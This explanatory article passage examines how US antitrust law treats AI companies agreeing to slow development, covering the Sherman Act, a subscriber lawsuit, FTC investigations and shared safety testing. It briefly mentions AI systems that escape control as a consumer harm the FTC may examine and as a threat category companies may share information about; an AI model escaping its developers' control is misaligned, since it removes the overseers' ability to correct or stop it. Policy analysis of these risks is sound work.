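Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a much smaller exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Asianet Newsable cites a Bloomberg report from September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption does not cover agreements to slow down.

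### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. An agreement to slow AI development is risky because a court could see it as rivals restricting output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

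Safety is a weak defence under this test. In 1978 a professional society defended its rule against engineers competing on price by arguing to the Supreme Court that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Companies that cited the race model to justify a slowdown would be making much the same argument.

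| What rivals agree to do | Likely treatment under current law |
|---|---|
| Share signs of an attack and ways to stop it | Generally lawful |
| Research safety methods together | Often lawful, with partial protection by statute |
| Ask the government for stricter rules | Generally lawful |
| Use a common safety standard | Often lawful, but risky if it shuts out competitors |
| Slow training or delay releases | High risk |

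The first row follows a 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Justice Department. The statement covers technical information such as threat signatures, not prices, output or business plans. Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act provides the partial protection for joint research. A company can also pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements.

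A lawsuit may test what kinds of coordination between AI companies antitrust law allows. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when rival executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

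The subscribers will have to prove that the executives made an agreement, rather than just holding the same opinion, and show that it harmed them. Legal 500 describes a case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available.

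Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but welcomed such guidance. One noted that industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to officials weighing safety against competition at all. But a letter would not stop customers from suing, so companies that wanted protection from private lawsuits would need an act of Congress.

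Congress could also set the pace itself, for example by imposing the waiting period between models that Amodei proposed in November. Companies would then be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with one another. One of the Chamber's experts preferred this approach, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public and that the government should regulate them in advance. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a slowdown that companies arrange among themselves, but not to a moratorium or compute cap imposed by statute.

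### What the FTC is investigating

Only one of the FTC inquiries into AI companies described here focused on competition. In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI about its security practices, its handling of personal data and how it developed its models. In 2024 it began studying how Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, could affect competition. Structural separation would cut the financial ties between these partners. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguishes the 2024 study from the newest inquiry, which the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026.

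The FTC's new investigation is about unfair and deceptive practices, and will probably include harm to consumers from AI systems that escape control. The agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face in July (The Indian Express, *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*). In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The investigation also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

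Consumer protection law lets the FTC act after the fact without proving that a company is a monopoly or has colluded with a rival. The FTC can also make a company hand over internal test results, which voluntary testers cannot do. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation.

### When the tests are the agreement

Shared testing can create antitrust problems. *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors can release their models. A threshold that one company's model already meets might delay a rival's release for months, even if everyone involved wanted a good test.

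Restricting access to a model because of test results can also look like anticompetitive exclusion. Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members used it to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. The commentary cites an April 2026 analysis arguing that this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act because it gave members exclusive access to an unusually capable model. Giving defenders a dangerous tool first is a common safety proposal, but a company outside the group could reasonably complain that the tool went to its competitors.

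Companies also have less official guidance than before. In December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which described some kinds of collaboration that enforcers would not normally challenge. The two agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. One research group suggested a safe harbour for joint research by companies with up to 25 percent of a market, but the combined share of the leading AI developers would probably exceed that.

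An agreement to act on test results, such as the coordinated pausing scheme of 2023, would carry even more antitrust risk, because competitors would have agreed to stop, even if only after a model failed a test. The subscribers' lawyers could make the same complaint about that agreement. Developers would face less risk if a government institute wrote the test and each company decided separately how to respond, or if Congress required a particular response.
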